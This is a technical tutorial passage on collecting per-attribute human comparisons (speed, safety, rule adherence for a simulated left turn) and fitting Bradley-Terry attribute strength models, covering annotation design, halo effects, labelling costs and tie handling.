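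Even with perfect labels, a normal walk may not score 0.5. Dong and colleagues told the people who sorted the videos that a value near 0.5 meant using both legs equally, but Yuan and colleagues rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Suppose the highest-scoring clip is 3 points above a normal walk and the lowest is 1 point below it. The normal walk then gets a rescaled score of $1/(1+3) = 0.25$, and a user who asks for 0.5 gets a robot that drags its right leg. Researchers can avoid this by checking the scores of normal clips after fitting. They could also split the attribute in two, asking which robot uses its legs more unevenly and, separately, which leg leads. A car's position between the left and right edges of its lane would need the same checks.

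### When definitions overlap

The instruction about falling appears under both stride and humanness. If one robot collapses with its feet a metre apart while another walks steadily in half-metre steps, annotators who follow the instructions will mark the first robot down on both attributes, even though its feet are farther apart.

The rule is reasonable because legs that splay in a fall have not taken a long step. But it puts both short, steady steps and falls at the low end of the stride scale. A user who asks for a short stride and uses the mask to ignore humanness cannot specify that shuffling is fine but stumbling is not. It would be cleaner to remove clips with falls or ask about stability separately, so that stride means only the distance between the feet.

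Some attributes are physically linked, and clearer definitions cannot separate them. Dong and colleagues told their annotators that the walker's torso generally sits higher when the angle between its legs is smaller. A long stride therefore tends to lower the torso on any two-legged robot, so a user who asks for the longest stride and the highest torso will not get both, however carefully the annotators worked.

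### Judging safety from a few seconds

Safety concerns what could have happened as well as what did, and serious harm is rare. Suppose that cars driving like A crash once in 500 turns and cars driving like B once in 5,000. If annotators compare 2,000 pairs with one turn of each kind, they can expect to see about four crashes, nearly all by cars like A. In roughly 99.8% of the pairs, neither car crashes, so labels under Yuan and colleagues' written rule would contain almost no information about safety. Annotators would have even less evidence as the driving improved, because crashes would become rarer.

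Near misses are more common, but judging them often depends on what the video doesn't show. The 0.8 m gap in clip A is more alarming if the oncoming driver braked hard to preserve it, and a short segment may not include the braking. Car B keeps its distance from the one car in view, but its slow turn keeps it across the opposite lane for longer, and another car may be approaching out of frame. A view from above helps, as do a few seconds of video before and after the turn.

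It may also help to replace the general question with questions about visible conditions. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes an early study in which Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots about the safety of landings that differed only in cloud ceiling, visibility and the fuel left at touchdown. They built a formula for each pilot's judgements, compared its predictions with the pilot's own choices between forty pairs of landings, and found the results satisfactory. But the pilots were experienced and knew the exact value of every condition that varied. Crowd workers watching five seconds of traffic have neither advantage, so the study supports breaking safety into parts more than it supports trusting a novice's overall verdict.

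### Conditions from decision analysis

Decision analysts who follow Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa check that a list of attributes is complete, that it contains no duplicates, and that preferences about some attributes do not depend on the levels of others. A list of attributes for judging the left turn can fail all three checks.

Completeness is the easiest to test. If two turns tie on speed, safety and rule adherence but people still prefer one of them, the list is missing an attribute. For example, if one car brakes so sharply that its passengers jerk against their seatbelts, most people would prefer the other turn, so the list lacks comfort. Users cannot ask for a missing attribute, and nothing in training preserves it.

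Duplicate attributes give one fact too much influence. If passing within 0.8 m of another car counts both as unsafe and as breaking the rule on giving way, and each attribute has a third of the weight, that one gap affects two thirds of the total. But two attributes can be correlated without being duplicates. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives the example of two drugs that would earn a company the same amount, one of which meets a greater medical need. If the company prefers that drug, medical need matters to it separately from money. Likewise, if people prefer the more law-abiding of two equally safe turns, rule adherence should be a separate attribute.

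The manual also warns against hastily dropping a criterion on which all the current options tie. For example, a question about red lights may still be useful even if no car in the clips runs one, because an agent trained on the clips may later do things that none of them show.

Preferential independence is a subtler condition. Keeney defines two attributes as preferentially independent of the rest if people's preferences between combinations of the two don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. For example, suppose one car turns in 6 seconds and keeps to its lane, while another takes 8 seconds and crosses a solid line. If both pass 4 m from the oncoming car, nearly everyone will choose the 6-second turn. If both pass at 0.8 m, some people will choose the slower one, because a small error at that distance does less damage at low speed. For these people, speed and rule adherence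 are not preferentially independent of the gap.

No weighted sum can represent these people's preferences. The two turns being compared have the same gap, so the safety term cancels and the sum must favour the same turn whether that gap is 0.8 m or 4 m. Ranking turns by their distance to a target vector has the same problem, because the squared distance is also a sum with one term per attribute.

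Morton gives the example of a buyer who values extra space in a house for throwing parties, but only if the price leaves enough money to throw them. *Multi-criteria analysis* offers two simple fixes for attributes that interact in this way. One is to merge them, for instance by judging gap and speed together as risk. The other is to reject every option below a minimum, such as any turn that passes within 1.5 m, provided that people stop minding the extra speed once the gap is large enough. The annotators' answers about which car is faster remain as useful as before, because the interaction causes difficulty only when somebody combines the attribute strengths.

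### Definitions for the left turn

The definitions below exclude the gap from rule adherence and speed from safety. The thresholds are suggestions and might well change after a pilot study.

| Attribute | Question for the annotator | Answer "equal" if |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Which car takes less time from crossing the stop line to being fully in the exit lane? | The times differ by less than half a second |
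| Safety | Which car keeps farther from other road users at its closest point? Count the distance as zero if it hits someone or forces someone to brake or swerve. | The smaller distance is at least four fifths of the larger, or both are zero, or both are over 5 m |
| Rule adherence | Which car breaks fewer of these rules: red lights, solid lines, the correct exit lane, the speed limit? Ignore distances to other road users. | Both break the same number |

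On speed, A ranks first (6 seconds), then C (8 seconds), then B (11 seconds), if none of them waits at the stop line. On safety, B ranks first with a closest distance of 4 m, then C (3 m), then A (0.8 m), assuming the oncoming driver did not have to react. On rule adherence, A and B are equal, and both rank above C, which crosses a solid line.

Small changes to the wording can reverse these results. If B spent 4 of its 11 seconds waiting behind the stop line, this definition would exclude the wait, so B would take 7 seconds and beat C. A passenger in a hurry might want the wait counted, but that would penalize a car for letting others go first.

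For times, a fixed half second is an easier tie rule to explain than Yuan and colleagues' tolerance of 0.2 m/s, which on a 30 m path amounts to a quarter of a second at A's pace and almost 0.9 seconds at B's. For distances, however, a fixed threshold works badly. Clip D, the turn that passes only 0.5 m from the oncoming car, leaves almost 40% less room than A. The four-fifths rule separates the two, but a tolerance of half a metre would count them as tied.

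Few people can tell 3 m from 4 m in a small video, so the simulator should print the time and the closest distance on each clip. With those measurements, a program could answer most of the questions, leaving people to judge things like whether another driver was forced to brake or was slowing down anyway.

*Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) recommends measures that are unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. The closest distance is clear and easy to apply, but it is neither direct nor comprehensive, because passing a cyclist at 2 m is far more dangerous at 50 km/h than at walking pace. It would be more direct to ask which turn would end in a collision more often if drivers repeated it a thousand times. Annotators would probably disagree more about that, and they would take speed into account, which would tie safety to speed again.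 The distance is the better choice for a first round of labels, as long as it isn't treated as a complete measure of safety.

Annotators need a "cannot tell" option, for example when a parked van hides the pavement. Researchers should drop these pairs, as Christiano and colleagues did. Recording them as "equal" would teach the model that the two turns were about equally safe.

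## Collecting the comparisons and checking the labels

Once the questions are settled, researchers choose pairs of clips, show them to annotators and work out which answers to trust. Most of the procedure is the same as for overall comparisons. The new difficulty is that one person answers several questions about the same two clips, so an opinion formed on one question can influence the answers to the others.

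### Which pairs to show

The simplest method is to draw pairs at random, but the mix of skill levels then depends on who was driving. Yuan and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs for each driving task, 800 by an agent of medium skill and 200 by an expert agent. About 64% of random pairs would then show two medium drivers, 32% would show one of each, and only 4%, or 80 pairs in 2,000, would show two experts. Questions about manner matter most for the expert pairs, because both cars will probably arrive unharmed.

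Their platform, Uni-RLHF, offers four ways of choosing pairs:

- Random sampling gives every pair the same chance.
- Disagreement sampling trains several reward models on the labels so far and picks the pairs on which their predictions differ most.
- Schedule sampling, for agents that are still learning, favours recent behaviour, so that annotators judge what the agent does now.
- Custom sampling uses a measure that the researcher supplies. For the left turn, this could be a closest distance below 2 m, which would bring in more near misses.

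Yuan and colleagues compared random and disagreement sampling with a custom entropy-based method, which picks the pairs for which the model's prediction of the winner is least certain. Each method was limited to 100 overall labels. Disagreement sampling started with 20 random pairs and added 40 more in each of two rounds. In the scores below, 0 is the performance of random actions and 100 is the performance of an expert.

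| Task | Random | Disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 47 | 64 | 63 |
| One-legged hopping robot | 43 | 63 | 45 |

Each figure averages three training runs, with standard deviations of up to 12 points, so the ranking is tentative. Entropy may have performed poorly on the hopping robot because a winner can be hard to predict when the clips really are tied, and the model learns little from another "equal" label.

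Choosing which pairs to compare is harder with several attributes, because a model's predictions may be confident about which of two cars is faster but very uncertain about which is safer. Adding up the disagreement over all the attributes gives a single set of pairs, so annotators can watch each pair once and answer every question about it. Choosing different pairs for each attribute would require them to watch more video.

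### The screen and the record

An annotator sees two clips side by side and, for each attribute, chooses left, equal or right. Dong and colleagues showed their three-second clips to 100 crowd workers and collected 4,000 labels for each of three robots. Workers could save their progress and stop whenever they liked.

Dong and colleagues also report that each worker had 120 labels to give. If that meant 120 per robot, each robot would have 12,000 labels, three times the reported number. More likely, each worker gave 120 labels in all, or about 40 per robot. The totals would then match exactly, but only if no two people judged the same pair, so nobody could calculate how often annotators agree on humanness or stride.

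For the two-legged walker, Yuan and colleagues list 4,000 pairs of 4-second clips, which makes 20,000 answers across five attributes. Their instructions for every task included five examples that experts had labelled and explained. For the Atari games, they also asked annotators to play for at least ten minutes before judging anyone else's play. Someone about to label left turns could first watch a dozen of them to learn what an ordinary gap looks like.

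The program stores the answers for each pair as a list with one label per attribute. It should also record who answered, how long they took, which clip was on the left and in what order the questions appeared. These details are easy to save, and most of the checks below depend on them. *RLHF-Blender* is another configurable interface, built for experiments on how types of feedback and human factors affect what a reward model learns.

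### Checking workers against experts

The 98% agreement with experts on the left turn came from a staged test. Experts labelled 300 segments. Five crowd annotators then labelled 100 each in three settings: with only the task description, with the five worked examples added, and with a filter added as well. Yuan and colleagues report that each addition raised accuracy significantly.

The filter mixes in pairs that experts have already labelled and discards work that falls below a set accuracy on them. Part of the 98% therefore comes from the filter itself, because it removes people who disagree with experts before the test measures agreement with experts. If eight workers agree with the experts 97% of the time and two guess at random between left and right, average agreement is about 88%. Dropping the two guessers raises it to 97% without anyone getting better at the task.

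Removing guessers is still worth doing, and it takes few check pairs. With 20 clear-cut pairs and a pass mark of 16, someone who guesses at random passes about 0.6% of the time, and someone who is right 95% of the time passes 99.7% of the time.

The 98% doesn't apply to attribute labels, because these annotators gave overall comparisons under a written rule. They mostly had to see whether a car finished, whether it crashed and which was faster. Judging the gap between two moving cars is a different skill, so each attribute needs its own check pairs. Small error rates also add up across attributes. If annotators labelled each of three attributes with 98% accuracy and made mistakes independently, 94% of the stored lists would be entirely correct. With five attributes, 90% would be.

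In one respect, though, expert checks suit attribute labels better than overall preferences. An annotator who disagrees with the experts about which car took less time has made a mistake. But when there is no written rule for which car is better overall, annotators may disagree with the experts because they give speed more weight, and discarding their answers replaces the crowd's priorities with the experts'.

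### The halo effect

Someone who likes how calmly car B drives may correctly call it safer than car A, but also call it more law-abiding, although both cars obey every rule. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which a general impression influences how people judge each separate quality. Edward Thorndike named it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), after studying army officers' ratings of their men. The officers rated physique, intelligence, leadership and character separately, but the ratings were more closely correlated than Thorndike found believable.

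In *The Halo Effect* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment closer to video labelling. Each student watched one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find the lecturer's appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. The students were largely unaware that the lecturer's manner had influenced these judgments. Telling annotators to judge each attribute on its own is therefore unlikely to be enough. However, both studies were about judging people, and the halo effect may well be weaker when annotators judge which of two cars is faster.

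The most thorough remedy is to ask about one attribute per pass. Annotators judge every pair on speed, and only later judge the same pairs on safety. By then they have probably forgotten most of their earlier answers, but they have to watch every clip again. Assigning each attribute to different people takes the same total viewing time and also keeps one person's impression of a clip from affecting the judgments on every attribute.

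Asking the questions in random order takes little effort. It doesn't stop a rater's general impression from affecting every answer, but it keeps the same attribute from always coming first and influencing the rest. If the program records the order, researchers can check whether the safety answers change when the speed question comes first.

Repeating a pair detects carelessness more readily than halo effects, because an annotator who favours car B on every question will do so again. Halo effects are easier to detect if the repeat asks only one of the questions. If an annotator calls B more law-abiding when all the questions appear together but calls the two cars equal when asked only about rule adherence, the other questions probably affected the first answer.

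### Finding a halo in the labels

Researchers can also check for a halo after collecting the answers. They code each answer as 1 if the left clip shows more of the attribute, −1 if the right clip does and 0 if they are equal, then calculate the correlation between two attributes across all pairs. If people like both attributes, a halo raises this correlation.

The correlation between two attributes' labels means little without a baseline. Among clips A, B and C, the faster car is always the less safe one, so correct labels for speed and safety have a correlation of −1. A correlation of zero would mean that something had gone badly wrong, though it could look like a sign that annotators had judged the attributes independently. The simulator's times and distances give the right baseline wherever it can measure them.

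Careless mistakes also shrink correlations towards zero. If annotators pick the wrong car with probability $e$ on each attribute, independently, and the two sides win equally often, the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{labels}} = (1-2e)^2 \, r_{\text{true}}.$$

With 5% mistakes, a true correlation of −1 becomes −0.81. Only a figure clearly above that suggests a halo.

A sharper test uses pairs that are tied on one attribute. Suppose that in 200 pairs both cars break the same number of rules, and annotators correctly answer "equal" for 140 but pick a car in the other 60. If they were only being careless, they would pick the car that keeps the larger gap about 30 times. If they pick it 48 times, chance is a very poor explanation. The cause could be a halo effect, or annotators may believe that passing close to another car breaks a rule, in which case the definition of rule-breaking needs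 rewriting.

For attributes that no program can measure, such as humanness, researchers have to compare people's answers with each other. They correlate one person's answers about stride with the same person's answers about humanness, then with another person's answers about humanness for the same pairs. If the first correlation is 0.5 and the second is 0.2, much of the link comes from individual impressions. An impression that everyone shares would raise both figures, so this test can miss it. Under the walker's definitions, a fall counts against both attributes, so some correlation would appear even between different people who answer carefully.

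### Asking for reasons as well as preferences

Some researchers keep the overall comparison and also ask people the reason for their choice. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) did this for driving style in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*. Their simulated car's reward used seven measured features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. After choosing between two trajectories, people said which feature was most responsible for their preference.

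The second answer is most useful when a choice has several possible explanations. Someone who prefers clip A to clip C may like the extra speed or may object to C crossing a solid line. Basu and colleagues model the chance that a person names feature $f$ as

$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta_f |\Delta_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,\theta_i |\Delta_i|}},$$

where $\theta_f$ is the person's weight on the feature, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two trajectories and $\beta$ measures how reliably people answer. Take a passenger who gives speed a weight of 0.3, safety 0.2 and rule adherence 0.5. On scales from 0 to 1, A and C differ by 0.4, about 0.7 and 1. With $\beta = 2.5$, the value that Basu and colleagues used for imperfect users, the passenger names rule adherence 56% of the time, safety 23% and speed 22%. The program works backwards from such answers to the weights.

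In simulations with up to 40 queries, the program found the true weights faster with the extra question than without it. Basu and colleagues then recruited ten students who had driven for at least a year. Each student answered 20 queries of each kind, and the program learned one reward from each set. The students then compared the driving that the two rewards produced in ten new traffic situations. In 74% of the comparisons, they chose the driving based on the extra question.

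This is encouraging, but answering two questions per query takes more effort than answering one. The experiment fixed the number of queries, not the number of answers or the time spent. The paper plots the benefit as curves but doesn't calculate how many plain comparisons would help as much as one reason. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount of time, so that the plain method could use more queries.

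In a pilot, people also made better overall choices when they were asked the second question along with the first. Their estimated reliability rose from 1.6 to 5.65. For two trajectories whose rewards differ by 0.5, that means choosing the better one 94% of the time instead of 69%. Basu and colleagues point out that their program had picked pairs that differed on very few features, which are easier to compare, so the questions themselves may account for little of the improvement.

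They also tested an "I don't know" option. In simulation, letting unsure users skip the second question raised the probability the program assigned to rewards close to the true one from 0.6 to 0.8. When the program also tried to predict who would skip and chose its queries accordingly, that probability fell to 0.23. Annotators should therefore have the option, but a program that tries to predict its use can perform worse.

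In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared asking about every feature with asking which features matter. They recruited 36 people online at $16 an hour and gave each 30 pairs of mushrooms that varied in six features, such as colour, weight and smell. Twelve people gave only overall preferences. Another twelve also said which mushroom they preferred on each feature. The last twelve did both and described the relevant features in words.

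The program can use the descriptions to generate more comparisons from each answer. If someone says that only rule adherence made them prefer clip A to clip C, the preference should still hold after swapping the two cars' speeds, their gaps, or both, so one answer yields four comparisons. When only one of six features matters and the mushrooms differ on all six, one answer yields 32.

The rewards learned with descriptions were the most accurate, and the advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. Peng and colleagues likewise show the gain as learning curves rather than as a number per query. People who answered about every feature without giving descriptions took significantly longer than those who gave only overall preferences, and they were more frustrated. The group that also gave descriptions showed no significant increase in time or frustration. This is surprising because that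 group had the most to do, but with twelve people per group, the study could easily have missed a real increase.

Neither experiment settles how well attribute comparisons work. The participants in the mushroom study applied tastiness formulas that the researchers had given them, so their answers did not reflect their own priorities. Both programs were also given features that had already been measured, whereas a strength model has to learn to recognise humanness from the labels. Exchanging speeds is easy in a list of numbers but hard in traffic, because a car that turned at a different speed would have met the oncoming car somewhere else.

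### Helping annotators see the difference

People also miss things in the clips. Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, first watched twelve people compare videos of a robot arm moving cans from a table to a bin. One participant failed to notice a can bumping the table. Another considered knocking a can over a serious error, but changed that standard halfway through after seeing the arm pick up a fallen can without trouble.

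Lyu and colleagues built an interface to prevent such problems. It has buttons that jump to key moments, such as collisions, and charts showing how unusual a measurement is. The first pairs differ widely, so that people see the range of behaviour before settling on their criteria. After every ten pairs or so, the interface repeats an earlier one and displays either praise for a consistent answer or a suggestion to rest.

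In the main study, 42 people each gave overall preferences for 105 pairs and 10 repeats. Half used the new screen, and the other half used a plain one with two videos and a progress bar.

| | Plain screen | Screen with aids |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Time per pair, including repeats | 12 seconds | 16 seconds |

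If we ignore ties, a person who makes random mistakes with probability $e$ gives the same answer twice with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. Consistency of 79% corresponds to mistakes on about 12% of pairs, and 89% to about 6%. The aids roughly halve the mistakes but take 39% more time. With the plain screen, a majority vote of three people would reduce mistakes to about 4%, but would take three times as much labelling time.

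Consistent answers can still be inaccurate. A screen that highlights collisions might lead everyone to give them more weight, which would make their answers more consistent whether or not collisions deserved that weight. This risk is greater for overall preferences than for attribute labels, where people already know what to look for. For the left turn, a button that jumps to the moment when the cars are closest would help people answer the safety question, with little risk of biasing them. People's confidence is a poor guide to how good their answers are, since the two groups reported similar confidence despite the difference in consistency.

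### Language models as annotators

A language model can do the labelling for far less money. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) used a small OpenAI model to train traffic lights at a simulated crossing. A program described each segment to the model in words, not video, including the queues in each lane, the number of vehicles that got through and the grams of carbon they emitted. The model assessed each segment on every objective, compared the two, and then gave one overall label: 1 or 2 for the better segment, or 0 if it was unsure or saw no difference.

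Each training run used about 20,000 labels, which cost $0.10 to $0.20 in total, according to Zhao and colleagues. Paying people $16 an hour to label the same number of pairs, at 14 seconds each, would have cost about $1,240. The reported total of 1 to 2 million tokens (the word fragments by which language model use is billed) works out to only 50 to 100 per label. That seems too few for two descriptions and a written analysis, so the true cost may be higher, but even ten times the reported cost would be only $1 to $2.

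The lights let through about as many vehicles as lights trained on the best of nine hand-tuned weighted sums, with slightly higher emissions (about 65 grams per second against 60). The instructions also affected each direction's share of the throughput. When traffic was equal in all directions and the prompt gave priority to north–south traffic because of buses, that direction received 58% of the throughput. When the prompt mentioned possible emergency vehicles, it received 77%.

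In this method, the language model assesses each objective before giving an overall label. Those assessments are the most interesting part for attribute comparisons, but Zhao and colleagues train the reward model only on the overall label, so new priorities need new labels. A program could compare the numbers for vehicles and carbon without a language model. Language models would be more useful for attributes such as courtesy, where their labels would need the same expert checks as people's labels, including checks for a halo effect.

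Zhao and colleagues discarded the 44% of labels that were 0, which removed any true ties along with the unsure answers. An annotation prompt needs separate codes for ties and unsure answers, as does the screen shown to human annotators.

### What the labels cost

Suppose that watching a pair takes $w$ seconds and each answer takes $a$ seconds. With $n$ pairs and $k$ attributes, the labelling time for one annotator per pair is

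$$T_{\text{one screen}} = n(w + ka), \qquad T_{\text{separate passes}} = nk(w + a).$$

If both clips start together, a pair lasts as long as its longer clip. A and B take 11 seconds, A and C take 8, and B and C take 11, for an average of 10. The cost estimate assumes 4 seconds per answer, 2,000 pairs and $16 an hour. A more careful project would have three people judge each pair, add 10% for repeated pairs and lose 10% of the work to filtering, which multiplies the cost by $3 \times 1.1 / 0.9$, or about 3.7.

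| Method | Seconds per pair | Hours | Wages, one annotator per pair | Wages, careful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall answer | 14 | 7.8 | $124 | $456 |
| Three attributes on one screen | 22 | 12.2 | $196 | $717 |
| Three attributes in separate passes | 42 | 23.3 | $373 | $1,369 |

Asking about three attributes on a shared screen costs only 57% more than asking for one overall answer, because annotators watch each pair only once. Asking about them in separate passes costs three times as much as one overall answer, the same as collecting overall answers from three people. The gap widens with longer lists, since going from three attributes to six adds 55% to the cost on one screen and doubles it in separate passes.

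These sums leave out platform fees and experts' time on definitions and check pairs, which may well cost more than the crowd's wages for a project of this size. A sensible compromise is to also put 200 of the 2,000 pairs through separate passes, which costs about $37. The remaining 1,800 need separate passes only if the answers differ noticeably from those on the shared screen.

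## Fitting the attribute strength model

The labels describe only the pairs that people watched. To score any other turn, researchers use the labels to train a strength model, which takes a trajectory as input and outputs one number for each attribute.

### The model and its loss

Suppose there are $k$ attributes, and let $z_i(\tau)$ be the model's raw score for trajectory $\tau$ on attribute $i$. Each attribute has its own Bradley-Terry probability:

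$$P_i(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{z_i(\tau_1)}}{e^{z_i(\tau_1)} + e^{z_i(\tau_2)}}.$$

This is the formula for overall comparisons with an attribute score in place of the summed reward. It gives the chance that an annotator says the first trajectory shows more of attribute $i$. If the label on that attribute is $(y_{i1}, y_{i2})$, the loss adds up the cross-entropy over all pairs and attributes:

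$$L = -\sum_{(\tau_1,\tau_2)} \; \sum_{i \in K_{12}} \left[\, y_{i1} \log P_i(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) + y_{i2} \log P_i(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1) \,\right].$$

Here $K_{12}$ is the set of attributes labelled for the pair. Dong and colleagues use this loss with every attribute labelled. Yuan and colleagues use the same model, but their printed formulas number the two segments 0 and 1 in some places and 1 and 2 in others. Their formula for the reward model, a later step, also omits the target vector from the denominator.

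Suppose clips A and B are labelled (1,0) for speed, (0,1) for safety and (0.5,0.5) for rule adherence. Before training, the model scores both clips about the same, so every probability is near 0.5. Each attribute then adds about $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the loss, for a total of about 2.08. Once the model is 95% sure that A is faster and B is safer, those two attributes add only 0.05 each. Rule adherence still adds 0.69, the lowest possible loss for an "equal" label. An attribute with many ties therefore has a high loss even when the model fits it perfectly, so comparing losses across attributes would be misleading.

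Bradley and Terry gave every item its own free strength. That works for chess players, who play many games, but most clips appear in only one or two comparisons. The strength model handles this by computing a clip's score from what happens in its trajectory, so an answer about one fast turn also changes the scores of other fast turns.

### Ties and missing labels

The label (0.5,0.5) counts a tie as half a win for each clip. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, point out that this violates the model's assumptions, since the formula has only two outcomes. They add that counting ties this way can still work well when only the strengths are needed, not the probability of each outcome.

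Statisticians have also given ties a probability of their own, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes the two best-known ways of doing so. In Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, a judge names a winner only if the lead seems larger than some threshold. This resembles the instruction to answer "equal" when two turns differ by less than half a second. In Davidson's model, from 1970, the chance of a tie between two clips whose scores differ by $d$ is

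$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu},$$

where $\nu$ measures how readily people call a tie.

Whether ties are counted as half-wins or handled with Davidson's model affects the size of the gaps more than the order. Suppose 100 people compare two turns on rule adherence, and 70 say "equal", 20 choose the first and 10 choose the second. Counting each tie as half a win for each turn gives 55 to 45, a lead of 0.20 in log-odds. Davidson's model estimates the lead from the people who chose a side, 20 to 10, which gives 0.69. If the 70 really saw no difference, the smaller lead seems more accurate. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), if all items are compared with each other equally often, Davidson's model gives the same ranking as awarding two points for a win and one for a tie.

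The more elaborate model doesn't always fit better either. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) tested Davidson's model against three crude rules for ties: give both sides a win, give each half a win, or ignore the tie. Although Davidson's model was designed to handle ties, it did clearly worse than all three. The data were results of machine learning algorithms, so the finding may not apply to people's judgments of clips.

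For the two-legged walker, most of the mismatch between human labels and the simulator's measurements comes from ties. Dong and colleagues found that the two agreed on 86% of pairs for speed and 84% for torso height. Excluding "equal" answers raised these figures to 97% and 98%. If the simulator never recorded a tie, about 12% of the speed answers and 14% of the torso height answers were "equal". At that rate, counting each tie as half a win for each side is probably good enough. If half the answers on an attribute are ties, it is worth trying a model that accounts for them, as *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses for reward models.

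The loss also accepts graded labels, such as the (0.75,0.25) that Yuan and colleagues mention for a clip that is only somewhat better. If that is the only label for a pair, the loss is smallest when the gap in strength is $\ln 3$, about 1.10, whereas with (1,0) the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

A missing label adds no term to the loss. Guan and colleagues store their ordered pairs separately for each attribute, and Torne and colleagues sum only over the attributes the annotator chose to judge for that pair. A missing label should never become (0.5,0.5), which marks a tie. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) makes this point about the features people cite when comparing two items. Most features go uncited in most comparisons, and a feature may go uncited because it didn't stand out, not because the items were alike.

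Unanswered questions can still distort the fit. If annotators skip the safety question whenever it is hard, the model trains only on easy pairs, and its predictions for hard pairs are overconfident. Also, if speed has 2,000 labels and safety has 500, speed dominates the loss of a shared network. Dividing each attribute's loss by its number of labels corrects this imbalance but doesn't correct the overconfidence caused by skipped questions.

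### Adding up states or reading the whole trajectory

Guan and colleagues score each state separately and add up the results:

$$z_i(\tau) = \sum_{t} f_i(s_t).$$

The function $f_i$ is a small three-layer neural network that also takes the attribute to be scored as input. A sum over states is ideal for the time a left turn takes, but it suits other attributes less well. For the left turn, with ten states per second, subtracting 0.1 per state gives −6 for clip A, −8 for clip C and −11 for clip B.

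| Attribute | Can a sum over single states represent it? |
|---|---|
| Time taken | Yes |
| Average torso height | Yes, if all clips are equally long |
| Number of rules broken | Roughly; a car that crosses a solid line slowly loses more points than one that crosses it fast |
| Closest distance to another car | Roughly, with a very steep penalty for short distances |
| Shaking | Only if each state includes some recent history |

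The closest distance is hard to capture by adding up per-step penalties because it depends on one moment. Suppose one car spends 20 steps at 4 m from another car, and a second car spends 5 steps at 3 m. The second came closer, so it should score lower on safety. If each step adds a penalty of $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the distance, the first car loses $20/16 = 1.25$ points and the second loses only $5/9 = 0.56$. To get the order right with a whole-number power, the penalty has to be $1/d^5$ or steeper. A network can learn such a steep curve, but only if the labels contain evidence of it.

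A single state shows where a robot arm is but not whether it is shaking, so Guan and colleagues gave the network five consecutive states stacked into one. Their summed scores rose with hand-made measures of the attributes, sometimes linearly. The method is evidently less limited in practice than the table suggests, at least on clips that the researchers generated to vary in exactly these attributes.

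Dong and colleagues process the whole trajectory at once with a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, in which the output at each position can depend on every other position. They add one learned vector to the sequence of states, and a final layer turns the output at that vector's position into $k$ scores. The network is small, with two layers, and they average the outputs of three separately trained copies. In principle, the network can represent everything in the table, including minimums, averages and the order of events.

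The model also accepts trajectories of any length, though it may not score every length well. Dong and colleagues' annotators labelled walker clips of 100 steps, but the planner works with pieces of 32 steps, so the model had to score pieces that may not contain a full stride.

According to Dong and colleagues, single steps cannot capture attribute strengths at all. That claim is plainly too strong for attributes such as time taken. Their experiments don't settle the question, because all the methods they compared used the same strength model.

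Torne and colleagues' method lies in between. It adds up one score per step, but each score depends on everything the robot has observed so far. For the left turn, the network could start from 5 m and subtract points only when the car comes closer than at any earlier step. Clip A would end on −4.2, C on −2 and B on −1, however long each turn took. Any score for a whole trajectory can be split up like this, and the step scores still show when the total changed. The method takes more computation because the network has to process a longer history at each step.

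The model can only use what is in its input, whichever design researchers choose. *HumanTracker* (2026) scores simulated human movement with a transformer whose input is 539 numbers per frame from the simulator, although people judged the movement on video, so the camera angle doesn't affect the score. But if the record of a left turn leaves out lane markings and traffic lights, the model can't learn to judge rule adherence, however many labels it is trained on.

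### The three left turns

Suppose that on safety, people choose B over A 95% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. In a real project these percentages would come from many similar pairs, not from repeated votes on the same two clips. As before, 95% gives B a lead of 2.94 over A, and 73% gives B a lead of $\ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99$ over C. If A's score is 0, then B's is 2.94 and C's is 1.95.

On speed, the order is reversed. People choose A over B 95% of the time and A over C 73% of the time, so B scores 0, C scores 1.95 and A scores 2.94. On rule adherence, A and B tie, and each beats C 95% of the time. The last column of the table shows each score divided by the highest score on that attribute, so the values run from 0 to 1.

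| Clip | Speed, raw | Safety, raw | Rule adherence, raw | Vector (speed, safety, rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.94 | 0 | 2.94 | (1, 0, 1) |
| B | 0 | 2.94 | 2.94 | (0, 1, 1) |
| C | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0 | (0.66, 0.66, 0) |

The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. C leads A by 1.95 on safety, so about 88% of people should call C safer. C scored about 0.7 on safety and 0.6 on speed when measured in metres and seconds, so the learned strengths are close to the measured ones.

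They are close because the percentages happen to suit the model, which assumes that if A leads C and C leads B, A's lead over B is the sum of the two. Annotators' choices may not follow this pattern. Suppose the screen shows each car's time, and annotators name the faster car 95% of the time in all three pairs, whether the difference is 2 seconds or 5. The best fit puts C exactly halfway between A and B, about 2.3 from each. It predicts that 91% will call A faster than C and 99% will call A faster than B, when the actual figure is 95% for both. C's strength falls to 0.5, although its time is nearer to A's than to B's.

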